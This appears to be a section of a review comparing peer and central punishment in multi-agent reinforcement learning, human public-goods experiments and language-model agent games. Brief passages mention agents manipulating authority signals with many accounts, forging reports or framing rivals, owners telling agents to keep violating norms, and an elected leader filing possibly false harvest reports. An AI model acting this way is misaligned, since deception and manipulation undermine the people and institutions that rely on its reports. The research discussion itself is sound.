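In some runs of the harvest game, the colour was blue, which no agent prefers. If an ordinary berry is worth 1, a red field gives half the agents 2 per berry and the other half 1, and a green field does the reverse. A blue field gives everyone 1, so compared with either alternative, half the agents lose and nobody gains. But an agent that tries to replant the field in red gets zapped for it, and a few red berries among many blue ones grow slowly.

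An authority that knew the agents' tastes could rule out blue, although it would still have to decide which half of the population to favour. Without that knowledge, it might also choose blue, but it could announce a different colour later, whereas the learners have no procedure for switching together.

### How a pointless rule can help

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) found that a rule with no direct benefit can still leave a group better off. In their experiment, the environment determines which acts are violations, and the agents do the punishing. They compare this to medieval Iceland, where a "law speaker" could publicly declare an act unlawful, but citizens had to shun outlaws themselves.

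Eight agents at a time, from a population of twelve, look for berries worth 4 points each. Berries are plentiful, so the agents don't compete for food. Berries of one colour are poisonous, and 100 steps after eating one, an agent gets only 1 point for each berry it eats. Because of the delay, the agent can't easily learn which berry was poisonous.

Köster and colleagues compared three sets of rules:

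| Condition | Forbidden berries | What happens to an agent that eats one |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | None | No mark |
| Important rule | The poisonous one | Other agents see it change colour |
| Important and pointless rules | The poisonous one and a harmless one | Other agents see it change colour |

Any agent can fire a punishing beam at another. The target loses 35 points and the punisher normally loses 20, but a punisher that hits a marked agent gains 15 instead. A violator can't see its own mark, so it can only learn from the punishment, which may come much sooner after the meal than the poison's effect does.

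The agents earned more total reward with the important rule than with no rules, even after subtracting the reward lost to enforcement, and they earned still more when the pointless rule was added. With both rules, they learned faster to punish violations and to avoid forbidden berries, including the poisonous one.

Köster and colleagues' explanation is that practice in enforcing one rule carries over to the other, because an agent notices the mark, approaches and aims in the same way whichever berry the violator ate. Compliance doesn't carry over, because an agent has to learn separately to recognise and avoid each berry. The pointless rule produces more marked agents to practise on, and once agents enforce reliably, eating poison is punished promptly and consistently. An earlier version of the paper, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*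 (2021), reports that populations first learned to stop punishing unmarked agents, which is consistent with enforcement improving before compliance.

Each correct punishment under the pointless rule loses the group 20 points, the value of five berries, because the target loses 35 and the punisher gains 15. The target did no harm, and agents also pass up a perfectly good food. But a poisoned agent loses 3 points on every berry it eats, so one such punishment makes up for its loss if the practice it provides eventually spares the group seven berries eaten while poisoned.

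Whether a designer should copy this depends on how much the agents still have to learn. The agents in the experiment began without knowing how to move or aim. Agents that can already recognise a violation and report it would benefit less from the practice, and the drawbacks would remain. Planting some violations of the useful rule might provide similar practice without banning anything harmless. The experiment also removed two of the usual obstacles to peer enforcement, because the marks were always correct and the environment rewarded the punishers.

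### Recognising whose rules count

The berry experiment had only one classification. On an open platform, the operator, a community's moderators and a self-appointed leader might all publish rules, and a newcomer would have to find out whose rules the other participants enforce. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) presents a language-model agent designed for this task, using GPT-4.

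The agent joins a farming village called Skymeadow, where it can harvest up to five kinds of fruit. It knows only that it should be a good citizen and that the village does better if everyone harvests the same fruit. At the start of each round, one or more chieftains announce which fruit to pick. The other villagers follow fixed programs and criticise anyone who picks the wrong fruit.

Before acting, the agent uses its language model to predict whether the community would criticise each possible action, and whether each chieftain would. It then uses the standard weighted majority algorithm to give more weight to chieftains whose judgements match the community's. For example, three chieftains might each start with a weight of 1, which the agent halves after each mismatch. If the first chieftain has no mismatches after three rounds, the second has two and the third has three, their weights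 are 1, 1/4 and 1/8, and the first has 73% of the total.

In one experiment, all the villagers ignored the only chieftain. The agent often obeyed the chieftain anyway when there was only one other villager, especially if there were more kinds of fruit to choose from, but almost never when there were five. An agent without the module kept picking the chieftain's fruit even when nobody else did and the villagers criticised it for this.

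In the other experiment there were several chieftains, and all the villagers followed the same one. The agent with the module picked that chieftain's fruit at least 90% of the time in every setting. The agent without it often failed to settle on the right fruit, particularly when few villagers were present to criticise its mistakes.

The tests were small, with three repeats per setting, and behaviour settled within four to eight rounds. The villagers were also unanimous, so there was always a right answer. In a divided community, the weights might never settle. The method could also be easy to manipulate. If authority depends on whom the others obey, someone who controls enough accounts could make a false chieftain look authoritative. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to manipulate institutions, and that they didn't study what motivates agents to enforce rules.

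In *Altared Environments*, Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues (2024) put the classification into the simulated environment, as an "altar" that encodes which actions the group treats as deserving a sanction. They compared simple reinforcement learners in worlds with and without an altar to see whether it helps them reach stable cooperation. Unlike the classifier of Vinitsky and colleagues, an altar doesn't require an agent to reconstruct the norm from a long record of punishments. But if the group stopped enforcing what the altar encoded, a newcomer would face the same problem as in Skymeadow.

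### Why a punishment action is often not enough

Vinitsky and colleagues and Köster and colleagues rewarded their learners for punishing correctly. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, consider such direct rewards unrealistic, since punishing normally leaves the punisher worse off. They also found that learners given only a punishment action, without further help, often fail to cooperate.

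One test was the Coin Game, in which two agents earn 1 point for any coin they collect, but the partner loses 2 points when an agent takes a coin of the partner's colour. Several standard learners with a punishment action kept taking each other's coins. They learned neither to punish effectively nor to expect punishment for taking the wrong coin. These failures probably sustain each other. An agent that punishes at random loses reward immediately and gains nothing in return, because its partner can't connect the penalty with any particular action.

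The proposed remedy, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation, has two parts. An agent's predictor network first learns which of another agent's possible actions would most reduce its own agent's reward. It gives each action a score, and the scores add up to 1. With four possible actions, any that scores above 1/4 counts as a violation. The highest-scoring action receives the full penalty, and other violations receive a share in proportion to their scores. If the scores are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the first action receives the full penalty, the second receives 60% of it, and the other two receive none.

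The other part adjusts how often the agent punishes. The agent divides time into windows and checks whether violations fell from one to the next. If they stayed common in six of the last ten windows despite punishment, it punishes only 40% of later violations. It doesn't count a low, steady rate of violations as a failure of punishment, since punishment may be what keeps the rate low.

In a public goods game with five agents, each contributes 1 unit or nothing, and the game triples the pot before sharing it equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own unit, so keeping the unit gains an agent 0.4. If each of the other four agents imposes a penalty of δ for not contributing, contributing is the better choice when 4δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.1. The cost of punishing does not affect this calculation, because an agent bears it whether or not it contributes, but it did affect cooperation in practice.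 With a penalty of 0.3 or more, agents cooperated fully at every cost tested, but with a penalty of 0.2 they did so only when the cost to the punisher was 0.4 or less.

Tang and colleagues also tested each part of the method in the Coin Game and three larger games. In the snowdrift game, an agent that clears a pile of snow loses 4 points, and everyone gains 6. In the stag hunt, agents can catch a hare alone for 1 point or a stag together for 10. In the foraging game, some agents can take forbidden berries, which permanently lowers the value of everyone else's berries. The table shows the group's total reward, averaged over five runs.

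| Game | Agents | Full method | Untrained predictor | Always punishes violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 2 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 24.6 |
| Snowdrift | 4 | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Foraging | 12 | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the predictor, which makes punishment consistent enough for others to learn from. Adjusting the frequency of punishment makes almost no difference when all the agents use the method, because violations soon become rare. It saves money against agents that never change, but an agent that violates the norm for long enough will be punished less and less. An owner who knew this could tell its agent to keep violating the norm.

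The method avoids second-order free riding but does not solve it. Agents learn which actions to take in the game, but a fixed formula determines when and how severely they punish, so no agent can learn to leave punishment to the others. An owner who could edit the formula would have a reason to set their own agent's share of the punishment to zero.

Tang and colleagues also ran a version of the classifier-based learner in the Coin Game. Both agents ended up punishing every action to earn the bonus and never learned to collect coins. With only two agents, each agent learns what the group disapproves of from a single partner, so a habit of punishing everything can reinforce itself.

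Adaptive punishment avoids this trap because each agent judges others by the harm they do to its own reward, not by what the group punishes. This works in the four test games, where an act that harms one agent usually harms the others too or has one clear victim. It might not work in the harvest game of Vinitsky and colleagues, where agents that prefer red berries lose reward when others plant green, and vice versa. Each half of the population could then learn to punish the other half for planting its preferred colour, unless something outside the agents' own rewards told them which colour to defend.

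## Experiments with people that compare the two arrangements

The simulated learners punished violators because their designers rewarded them for it or wrote a formula that applied the punishment. People in a laboratory must decide for themselves whether to pay to punish someone. An experimenter can isolate the effect of who punishes by giving the power to punish to one person in some groups and to everyone in others, while keeping the game the same. Designers of agent societies already borrow games and behavioural assumptions from these experiments.

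### Contributions can rise while earnings fall

Three outcomes matter when comparing the two arrangements: how much members contribute, what they earn after the cost of punishment, and how often they are punished despite having contributed. An arrangement that improves one of these may not improve the others.

Suppose four people in the public goods game each contribute 10 of their 20 tokens and earn 26. Punishment then raises each contribution to 15, which would increase each person's earnings to 29. But if each person also spends one token on punishing others and loses three from being punished, everyone ends with 25, one token less than when they contributed 10.

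At these rates, each token spent on punishment costs the group four tokens in total, while each extra token contributed to the pot gains it 0.6. The group therefore benefits only if each token of punishment raises total contributions across all rounds by more than about 6.7 tokens.

### One punisher or four

Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016), in *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, compared groups that differed only in who could punish. They put 240 students in Bonn into groups of five for 30 rounds. Four members received 20 tokens each per round and chose how many to contribute. Each contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to every member, including the fifth, an authority who could not contribute. In half the groups only the authority could punish, and in the other half only the four contributors could.

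Under both arrangements, each punishment point took three tokens from its target and two in total from the rest of the group. If a contributor punished, that person and the authority each lost one token. If the authority punished, it lost one token and the three contributors who weren't the target split the loss of the other. The authority was chosen at random, so its power could not seem more legitimate because of a vote.

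Everyone saw the same report of each contribution. Reports were accurate 100%, 75% or 50% of the time, depending on the group. A wrong report showed a different amount, chosen at random. At 75% accuracy, a member who contributed everything therefore appeared to hold something back in one round out of four.

When reports were fully accurate, most contributions were close to the maximum of 20 under both arrangements, and the two did not differ significantly in contributions, punishment or group earnings. At 50% accuracy, contributions were lower under both, again with no significant difference between them. At 75%, peers punished more in the first 15 rounds, and contributions in the last 15 were higher under peers than under an authority.

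The extra punishment cancelled much of the gain, and group earnings did not differ significantly in either half. Fischer and colleagues say that peers were less efficient early on, but their test gives p = 0.142, which is above even their lenient 10% threshold. With only eight groups in each of the six conditions, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Peers and authorities differed more clearly in whom they punished. At every level of accuracy, peers punished some members who had apparently contributed more than the punisher. Authorities showed no significant tendency to punish above-average contributors. They also had less reason to, because they couldn't contribute and so didn't look bad beside a generous member, and because nobody could punish them in return.

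Members also reacted differently to undeserved punishment from an authority than from peers. With perfect reports, above-average contributors who were not punished cut their next contribution by 1.3 tokens under an authority and 1.0 under peers. Those punished by an authority raised it by 1.8 tokens, while those punished by peers cut it by 1.5. Fischer and colleagues suggest that members took the authority's punishment, but not their peers', as a demand to contribute more.

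Other comparisons with randomly chosen punishers gave different results. Fischer and colleagues cite two in which contributions were higher with peer punishment. In a third, where the authority changed every round and punishment was expensive, cooperation was similar but peers wasted more on punishment. *Strike one hundred to educate one* cites a meta-analysis that found peer punishment more effective than central punishment. One reason may be that if a single authority is unwilling to pay to punish, nobody else can step in.

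### Punishing people who contribute

Punishment of contributors was a minor problem in Bonn, but in some places it can make peer enforcement useless. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter, 2008) reports an experiment in which 1,120 students in 16 cities played the four-person public goods game with the usual 20 tokens each. Groups stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. Members saw each other's contributions and, in the rounds with punishment, could pay one token to remove three from another member. They never learned who had punished them. The table gives average contributions in nine of the cities.

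| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Before the costs of punishment are deducted, average earnings are 20 tokens plus 0.6 times the average contribution, so the students in Boston gained 5.2 tokens per round. In Muscat, Riyadh and Athens, average contributions did not rise, so punishment can only have lowered earnings.

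Antisocial punishment, which means punishing people who contributed as much as the punisher or more, explains much of the variation. Students in every city punished people who contributed less than they did, but in some cities they punished equal or higher contributors just as harshly. The more antisocial punishment a city's students imposed, the less they contributed, with a rank correlation of −0.90. A low contributor has little reason to give more if high contributors get punished too.

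Herrmann and colleagues classed punishment as antisocial if the punished student had contributed at least as much as the punisher. This includes cases where neither had contributed anything, so some of the "antisocial" punishment in cities with low contributions may have been directed at free riders.

Retaliation is a likely motive for punishing people who contributed as much as the punisher or more. Across all cities, students did this more after being punished in the previous round. They didn't know who had punished them, but had good reason to suspect high contributors. The link was highly significant in seven cities and weak or absent in others, so some students probably had other motives, such as wanting to finish ahead of the rest or resenting people who made them look selfish.

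Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries with a weaker rule of law and more tolerance of tax evasion and fare dodging. This is only a correlation, but it suggests peer enforcement works best where formal enforcement works well, so it may be a poor replacement for a failing authority.

### Does it help to require agreement?

A group can let its members punish each other, but only when several of them agree, so that no one can take revenge alone. *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game* (van Miltenburg, Przepiorka and Buskens, 2017) reports an experiment in which 252 people played in groups of six that changed every round. Each person contributed either all 20 of their points or nothing. Each contributed point returned 0.4 points to every member, so a person earned 12 points more by keeping the 20 than by contributing them. A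 punisher lost 2 points and the target lost 6. After 15 rounds without punishment, participants played 15 rounds under one of three rules, which required one, two or three members to choose the same target before punishment took effect.

In half of the sessions, each member had a 20% chance of seeing any other member's choice wrongly, independently of what the others saw. Suppose three of the five other members punish everyone who appears not to have contributed. A contributor then has a 48.8% chance of being punished by at least one of them. If all three must agree before anyone is punished, that chance falls to 0.8%, but a free rider has a 48.8% chance of escaping, because one member's mistake is enough to prevent punishment.

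| Punishers needed | Expected loss of a free rider | Expected loss of a contributor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 14.40 | 3.60 | 10.80 |
| Two | 13.82 | 1.30 | 12.53 |
| Three | 9.22 | 0.14 | 9.07 |

The difference must exceed the 12 points gained by free riding, so with three willing punishers only the two-member rule deters a self-interested person. Van Miltenburg and colleagues therefore expected that rule to work best with errors. The next table compares the results with the rounds without punishment.

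| Punishers needed | Cooperation, no errors | Earnings, no errors | Cooperation, 20% errors | Earnings, 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | +42 percentage points | +2.9 points | +30 percentage points | −1.7 points |
| Two | +71 | +12.6 | −3 (not significant) | −2.6 |
| Three | +77 | +16.9 | +4 (not significant) | −1.3 |

When participants observed without error, requiring agreement before punishment raised both cooperation and earnings. When they made errors, individual punishment still raised cooperation, but requiring agreement removed that gain. Earnings were then lower under all three punishment rules than without punishment, even under the rule that raised cooperation.

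The calculation was wrong because it treated the number of willing punishers as fixed. Under the two-member rule, participants were 74 percentage points less likely to vote to punish an apparent free rider when what they saw might be wrong. The risk of a failed vote doesn't explain this, because members paid the 2 points only if the punishment took effect. Requiring two members to agree did protect contributors, but members punished too few free riders to deter anyone.

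Each combination of rule and accuracy had only two sessions, with 36 to 48 people in total. People interacted within a session and could copy each other's habits, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of people acting separately would. The main conclusions still held in a stricter analysis that allowed for this.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues discuss a 2015 experiment by Ambrus and Greiner that had the opposite result. Requiring agreement helped both with and without errors. The groups had five members and stayed together, only 10% of observations were wrong, and free riders were never mistaken for contributors. All members also saw the same report, and agreement can't correct an error that everyone shares, so voting must have helped in some other way, perhaps by preventing antisocial punishment.

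Two further experiments they describe, both without errors, fit this explanation. In one, antisocial punishment was common under individual punishment, and requiring two punishers raised cooperation and earnings. In the other, antisocial punishment was rare, and requiring more agreement mainly blocked justified punishment.

A content platform that waited for two monitors to report a post would face the same trade-off. The second report would add little protection if both monitors ran the same software and made the same mistakes.

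### Giving one's power to someone else

Members can also choose who should punish, rather than vote on each punishment. Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016), in *Building the Leviathan*, tested this with 350 people in groups of five over 20 rounds. Each person had 20 units per round, and each unit contributed returned 0.3 units to every member. Everyone saw who contributed what, and afterwards who punished whom.

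Each member started with a power of 1, meaning each unit they spent on punishment removed one unit from the target. Members could transfer any part of their power to others for free, and change the transfer in later rounds. If A gave all their power to B, B's power rose to 2, and each unit B spent removed two units from the target.

A free rider gained 14 units by keeping all 20. A punisher could spend at most 10 units on one target, so nobody with a power of 1 could deter a complete free rider alone. Someone with a power of 2 could deter one by spending 7.

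The experiment had three conditions. In the fixed condition, 80 people kept their power of 1. In the voluntary condition, 135 people could transfer it. In the third condition, another 135 people were in groups, each of which was given the changing distribution of power from one of the voluntary groups and had no say in it.

Members in all conditions contributed about half their units at first. Contributions then fell by an estimated 0.28 units per round in the fixed condition but rose slightly in the voluntary one. The trend in the copied condition did not differ significantly from that in the fixed one. Earnings grew faster with voluntary transfers than in either other condition, so concentrating power was not enough by itself, and it mattered that members could choose who received it.

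Members mostly gave power to people who contributed and who had spent money on punishing free riders. Those who gave it away tended to punish little. These members were still second-order free riders, because the powerful members paid for the punishment and earned less than average. But giving up their power made punishment cheaper for those willing to do it, and the other members did not punish them for delegating.

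Cooperation rose in 17 of the 27 voluntary groups and fell in the other ten. Both sets of groups contributed similar amounts at the start and transferred similar amounts of power for most of the experiment. But members of the successful groups gave power to someone who reliably punished free riders, while members of the unsuccessful groups spread it around or passed it in circles.

Punishers initially paid as much as their targets lost, which put peer punishment at a disadvantage. Peer punishment works much better at the usual rate, where the target loses three units for each unit the punisher pays. Gross and colleagues did not test whether delegation would still help at that rate.

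### Leaving punishment to the strongest member

Groups sometimes settle on a punisher without any transfer or vote. In *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015), people played 30 rounds in groups of four that changed every round. One random member could steal half of what each of the other three had. If any victim paid to reclaim the stolen money, all three victims got theirs back, so a second punisher achieved nothing. In the last 15 rounds, a thief who was caught also paid a penalty.

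In some groups, reclaiming the money cost a victim less than the theft had, and in others it cost more. In half of the groups of each kind, one victim could reclaim the money at a slightly lower cost than the other two could. Diekmann and Przepiorka call this person the strong member.

| Cost of punishing | Strong member? | Thefts punished | Punished by exactly one victim | Stealing rate with a penalty |
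|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the loss | No | 73% | 50% | 39% |
| Below the loss | Yes | 81% | 66% | 21% |
| Above the loss | No | 44% | 35% | 63% |
| Above the loss | Yes | 60% | 53% | 41% |

When the three victims are equal, each hopes that another will pay to act. If each acts with probability p, the chance that neither of the other two acts is (1 − p)². A victim is indifferent between acting and waiting when the cost of acting equals the stolen amount times this chance. If the cost is half the stolen amount, p is 29% and at least one victim acts about 65% of the time.

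A strong member makes it easier to know who should act. The participants could not talk, but they mostly left punishment to the strong member, even when that member lost money by punishing. With a strong member, thieves were punished more often and fewer victims paid to punish unnecessarily. When punishing cost less than the loss, two or more victims paid in 23% of thefts without a strong member and 15% with one.

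A platform could use this by giving one agent slightly easier access to evidence, without giving it any special right to punish. But players in the game always knew who had stolen, so Diekmann and Przepiorka's results don't show whether a strong member would also punish the innocent.

### Elected monitors

Baldassarri and Grossman (2011), in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, tested whether it matters how a single punisher is chosen. Their participants were 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 producer cooperatives, so they played within existing communities. In some groups, one member was picked at random to be the monitor, the only person who could punish. In others, the members elected the monitor by secret ballot, and the monitor had the same powers.

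A randomly chosen monitor raised the farmers' contributions, and an elected one raised them further. Fischer and colleagues note that both kinds of monitor punished in much the same way, so the farmers seem to have responded to the election rather than to harsher penalties. This is the best evidence in this section that a monitor's legitimacy affects contributions.

But elections also changed who became the monitor. According to F1000's *Legitimate authority?* (2011), elected monitors were more often male, locally born, educated and rich. The farmers may have contributed more partly because of the monitor's standing in the community. An experiment could separate this from the effect of voting by appointing people with the same characteristics without an election.

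*Strike one hundred to educate one* also states that elected authorities do better than peers. The Ugandan experiment can't confirm this, because it compared two ways of choosing a central punisher and had no peer punishment.

Letting members decide can also fail. Eriksson and Strimling (2012), in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, grouped cooperative people together and uncooperative people together, based on how they had played a public goods game. When the experimenters imposed rules with monitoring and heavy punishments, both kinds of group made high contributions. When groups could vote on the rules, the uncooperative groups did not reach high contributions. Similarly, agents in a society where most want weak enforcement could elect a monitor who enforces norms weakly.

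### Paying for a police force

In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) let people choose between punishing others themselves and paying for "police" in advance. To test predictions from Sigmund and colleagues' evolutionary model, they put 100 people in 20 groups of five. Eight groups had both options in the main game.

In each round, a person could stay out and receive €0.40, or take part and contribute either €0.50 or nothing. The game multiplied contributions by 3.1 and shared them among the participants. To punish as a peer, someone waited to see the contributions and then paid €0.50 for each person they punished, and that person lost €1. To fund police, someone paid €0.50 before seeing the contributions, and each payment added €1 to the fine for every free rider.

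For the first ten rounds, punishment applied only to free riders. People contributed at high rates and used both peer punishment and police sparingly, though slightly more people paid for police. For the next 15 rounds, the experimenters extended punishment to contributors who did not help punish. Most members then paid for police in 87.5% of the last ten rounds, and peer punishment almost disappeared.

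If the other four members paid, a contributor who refused to pay saved €0.50 and lost €4. Traulsen and colleagues describe the payers as trapping one another, and the experimenters had imposed the rule that made this possible. The result therefore doesn't show that people simply like police better.

The police were also expensive. If everyone contributes and pays for the police, each person earns €0.55, compared with €1.05 if everyone contributes and nobody punishes. Free riding fell with police and the extended fines, but earnings averaged about €0.51 per round, only €0.11 more than staying out and about a third less than the experiment's highest average of €0.79. Traulsen and colleagues deliberately used an expensive pool to follow the model, so members might have been better off if one or two payers could have funded the police.

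People also had to direct any punishment at a type of behaviour, not at a particular person. This protected contributors from personal revenge, although under the extended rule they could still lose money for not helping to punish.

### What the laboratory leaves out

None of these central authorities had much opportunity to be corrupt. The authority in Bonn had to pay to punish, could not keep the fines and earned more when others contributed. The police in the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues were a rule that always applied the same fine, so they could not take bribes or misuse the fees.

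Real enforcers may profit from punishing. Raihani and Bshary describe small-scale societies in which people who detect a violation keep part of the fine. They also describe an experiment in Liberia in which punishment by leaders increased cooperation when the leaders received a flat fee, but not when they gained from the punishment itself. This fits Alam and Rai's finding that people share less when a punisher earns a bonus for punishing.

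The errors in these experiments were also random. Participants could not disguise free riding, forge a report or frame a rival, as some of the agents that Ye and Steinhardt studied tried to do. A single authority may be more vulnerable to deliberate deception than to random error, because a violator has to learn the weaknesses of only one judge.

The experiments also limited opportunities for retaliation. Fischer and colleagues shuffled members' numbers every round, which made grudges hard to pursue, and Herrmann and colleagues kept punishers anonymous. On a platform with signed messages and permanent records, agents would know who had punished them, but software agents might not retaliate unless their training or instructions gave them a reason to.

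The laboratory groups had only four to six members, so one person could watch everyone else. Fischer and colleagues also made punishment cost the same under both arrangements. This was necessary to isolate the effect of central power, but it removed any savings a large authority might make by sharing equipment and records across thousands of cases, and any delays it might suffer if those cases all arrived at once.

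## Language-model agents under peer and central sanctions

Language models can play the same laboratory games as people, and researchers can easily repeat a game with a different model, prompt or institution. But researchers often change several of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which results come from sanctions.

### Agents that choose whether to accept sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents decide whether to join a group with sanctions. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups and chose how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pot. The game multiplied each pot by 1.6 and split it among the group's members. Members of the sanctioning group could then spend up to 20 more tokens rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on reward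 gave the target one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. Members of the other group couldn't respond to free riding.

The agents couldn't talk, and their labels changed every round, so none of them could build a reputation. The prompts explained the rules but didn't suggest a goal. The table compares the models with people in an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

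| Players | Average contribution | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 | Near 0% by the end |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% |
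| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 7.2% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% |

The reasoning models contributed less, but o3-mini at medium effort never free rode. It always joined the sanctioning group and kept its contribution at a middling level whatever the others did. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran most models five times, but o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini only once. They collected the data in early 2025, so the results may not hold for newer reasoning models.

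People mostly punished, while every model mostly rewarded. Rewards cost little for a group that already cooperates. If all seven agents are in the sanctioning group, an agent that contributes 20 tokens loses about 15.4, because it gets back only 1.6/7 of each token. The other six could make up for this by rewarding it with about 2.6 tokens each. If everyone contributes and rewards the others this way, each agent pays out 15.4 tokens and receives 15.4, so the group loses nothing by rewarding. Taking 15.4 tokens from a free rider costs the punishers about 5.1 in total, and the group loses both amounts.

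However, rewards discourage free riding only if free riders don't get them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ask whether the models understand deterrence or simply prefer pleasant interactions. GPT-4o punished so rarely that punishment can't explain its contributions, although the possibility of punishment might.

The agents also chose their own groups, so cooperative models may have preferred the sanctioning group rather than become cooperative because of it. One o1-mini agent explained that it contributed nothing because the sanction-free group had no way to enforce cooperation. It might have behaved differently under sanctions it couldn't avoid, but the game didn't test this.

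### Strategies written into the prompt

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) reports that explicit punishment reinforced cooperation. Eight agents form two groups, and each group eats out together and splits the bill. Each agent orders either a budget meal or a premium one, which it prefers. If four agents share the bill and one orders a meal that costs 12 more, that agent pays only 3 of the extra 12.

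After ordering, agents decide whether to scold those who chose the premium meal. Punishing costs the punisher something and usually costs the target more. Each agent follows one of four strategies from a mathematical model by Boyd and Richerson:

- A cooperator-punisher always orders the budget meal and punishes agents that don't.
- A reluctant cooperator orders the premium meal until someone punishes it, then switches to the budget meal for good.
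- An easy-going cooperator always orders the budget meal and never punishes.
- A moralist always orders the budget meal and punishes both violators and agents that fail to punish.

The researchers wrote these strategies into the prompts, which makes the result less surprising. Three of the strategies always cooperate, and the fourth cooperates after one punishment. If the agents follow their instructions, everyone orders the budget meal once each reluctant cooperator has been punished. The simulation therefore shows that language models can act out a punishment strategy, but not that they would choose one or respond to punishment without being told how.

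Agents can change strategy, but a formula determines how likely this is. An agent A compares its payoff π_A with the payoff π_B of a randomly chosen agent B, and copies B's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(π_B − π_A))),

where β sets how strongly payoffs matter. With β = 1, the probability is 50% if the two payoffs are equal and 88% if B is ahead by 2. The formula therefore favours the easy-going cooperator, a second-order free rider, over the cooperator-punisher unless a moralist punishes it for doing nothing.

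### Punishment that didn't raise contributions

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, let models punish each other without prescribing a strategy. The Qwen 2.5 models ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. In each setting, 24 groups of four played the public goods game that Herrmann and colleagues had used with people, with the same kind of punishment.

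In published data from people, punishment raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. In the models, it lowered contributions slightly at every size.

| Parameters (billions) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Change in punishment received per extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 |
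| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 |

A positive number in the last column means that agents received more punishment when they contributed more. Three of the six models showed this antisocial pattern, and only the largest clearly punished low contributors more. Retaliation doesn't seem to be the reason, because agents that had just been punished were hardly more likely to punish in the next round. In the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models, the pattern was already present in the first round, when no agent had yet been punished.

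The small drop in contributions is weak evidence that punishment does harm. Teo also tried calling the sanction a "deduction", a "fee", "points" or a "punishment" while keeping the costs the same. The 14-billion-parameter model's final contributions ranged from 5.92 to 10.70 tokens depending on the word, a much larger difference than the drop from adding punishment. The 7-billion-parameter model contributed 16.03 tokens when the sanction was called a "fee", slightly more than it did without punishment.

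Punishment may not have helped because the contribution prompts, as printed in the paper, don't mention that punishment will follow. If the agents received no other instructions, they could detect punishment only as an unexplained fall in their earnings, which they might just as easily have attributed to their own contributions. The program also counted any punishment reply it couldn't parse as zero, so some intended punishments may not have been applied. The paper is a working draft by a single author, and the models are small by 2026 standards.

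People also had more room to increase their contributions. Without punishment, their contributions had fallen to 3 tokens by the end, while the 7-billion-parameter model was still contributing more than 15 and could have added only 4.4. This doesn't explain the result for the 32-billion-parameter model, which contributed 8 tokens and could have given many more.

All three results make sense if punishment changes a language model's behaviour only when the model can connect the penalty to what it did. In the restaurant simulation, the prompt makes that connection. Agents that chose between groups had read about the sanctions and could see who had received them. Teo's agents apparently had neither kind of information. The purchasing agents that Okamoto and colleagues studied also fit this pattern, since some complied far more often after reading that another company had been fined. Adding one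 sentence about punishment to Teo's contribution prompt would be an easy way to test this explanation.

### Elected leaders without sanctions

A group that is bad at punishing could give the job to a leader, but some leaders in these studies cannot punish. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) studied groups that harvest a shared resource for up to six cycles. The resource regrows after each harvest, but the game ends if too little is left.

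Candidates propose agendas and the other agents vote. The winner's agenda then guides the harvest, in which each agent privately decides how much to take. Only the leader sees how much every agent actually took. It writes a report, which may be false, and opens a discussion.

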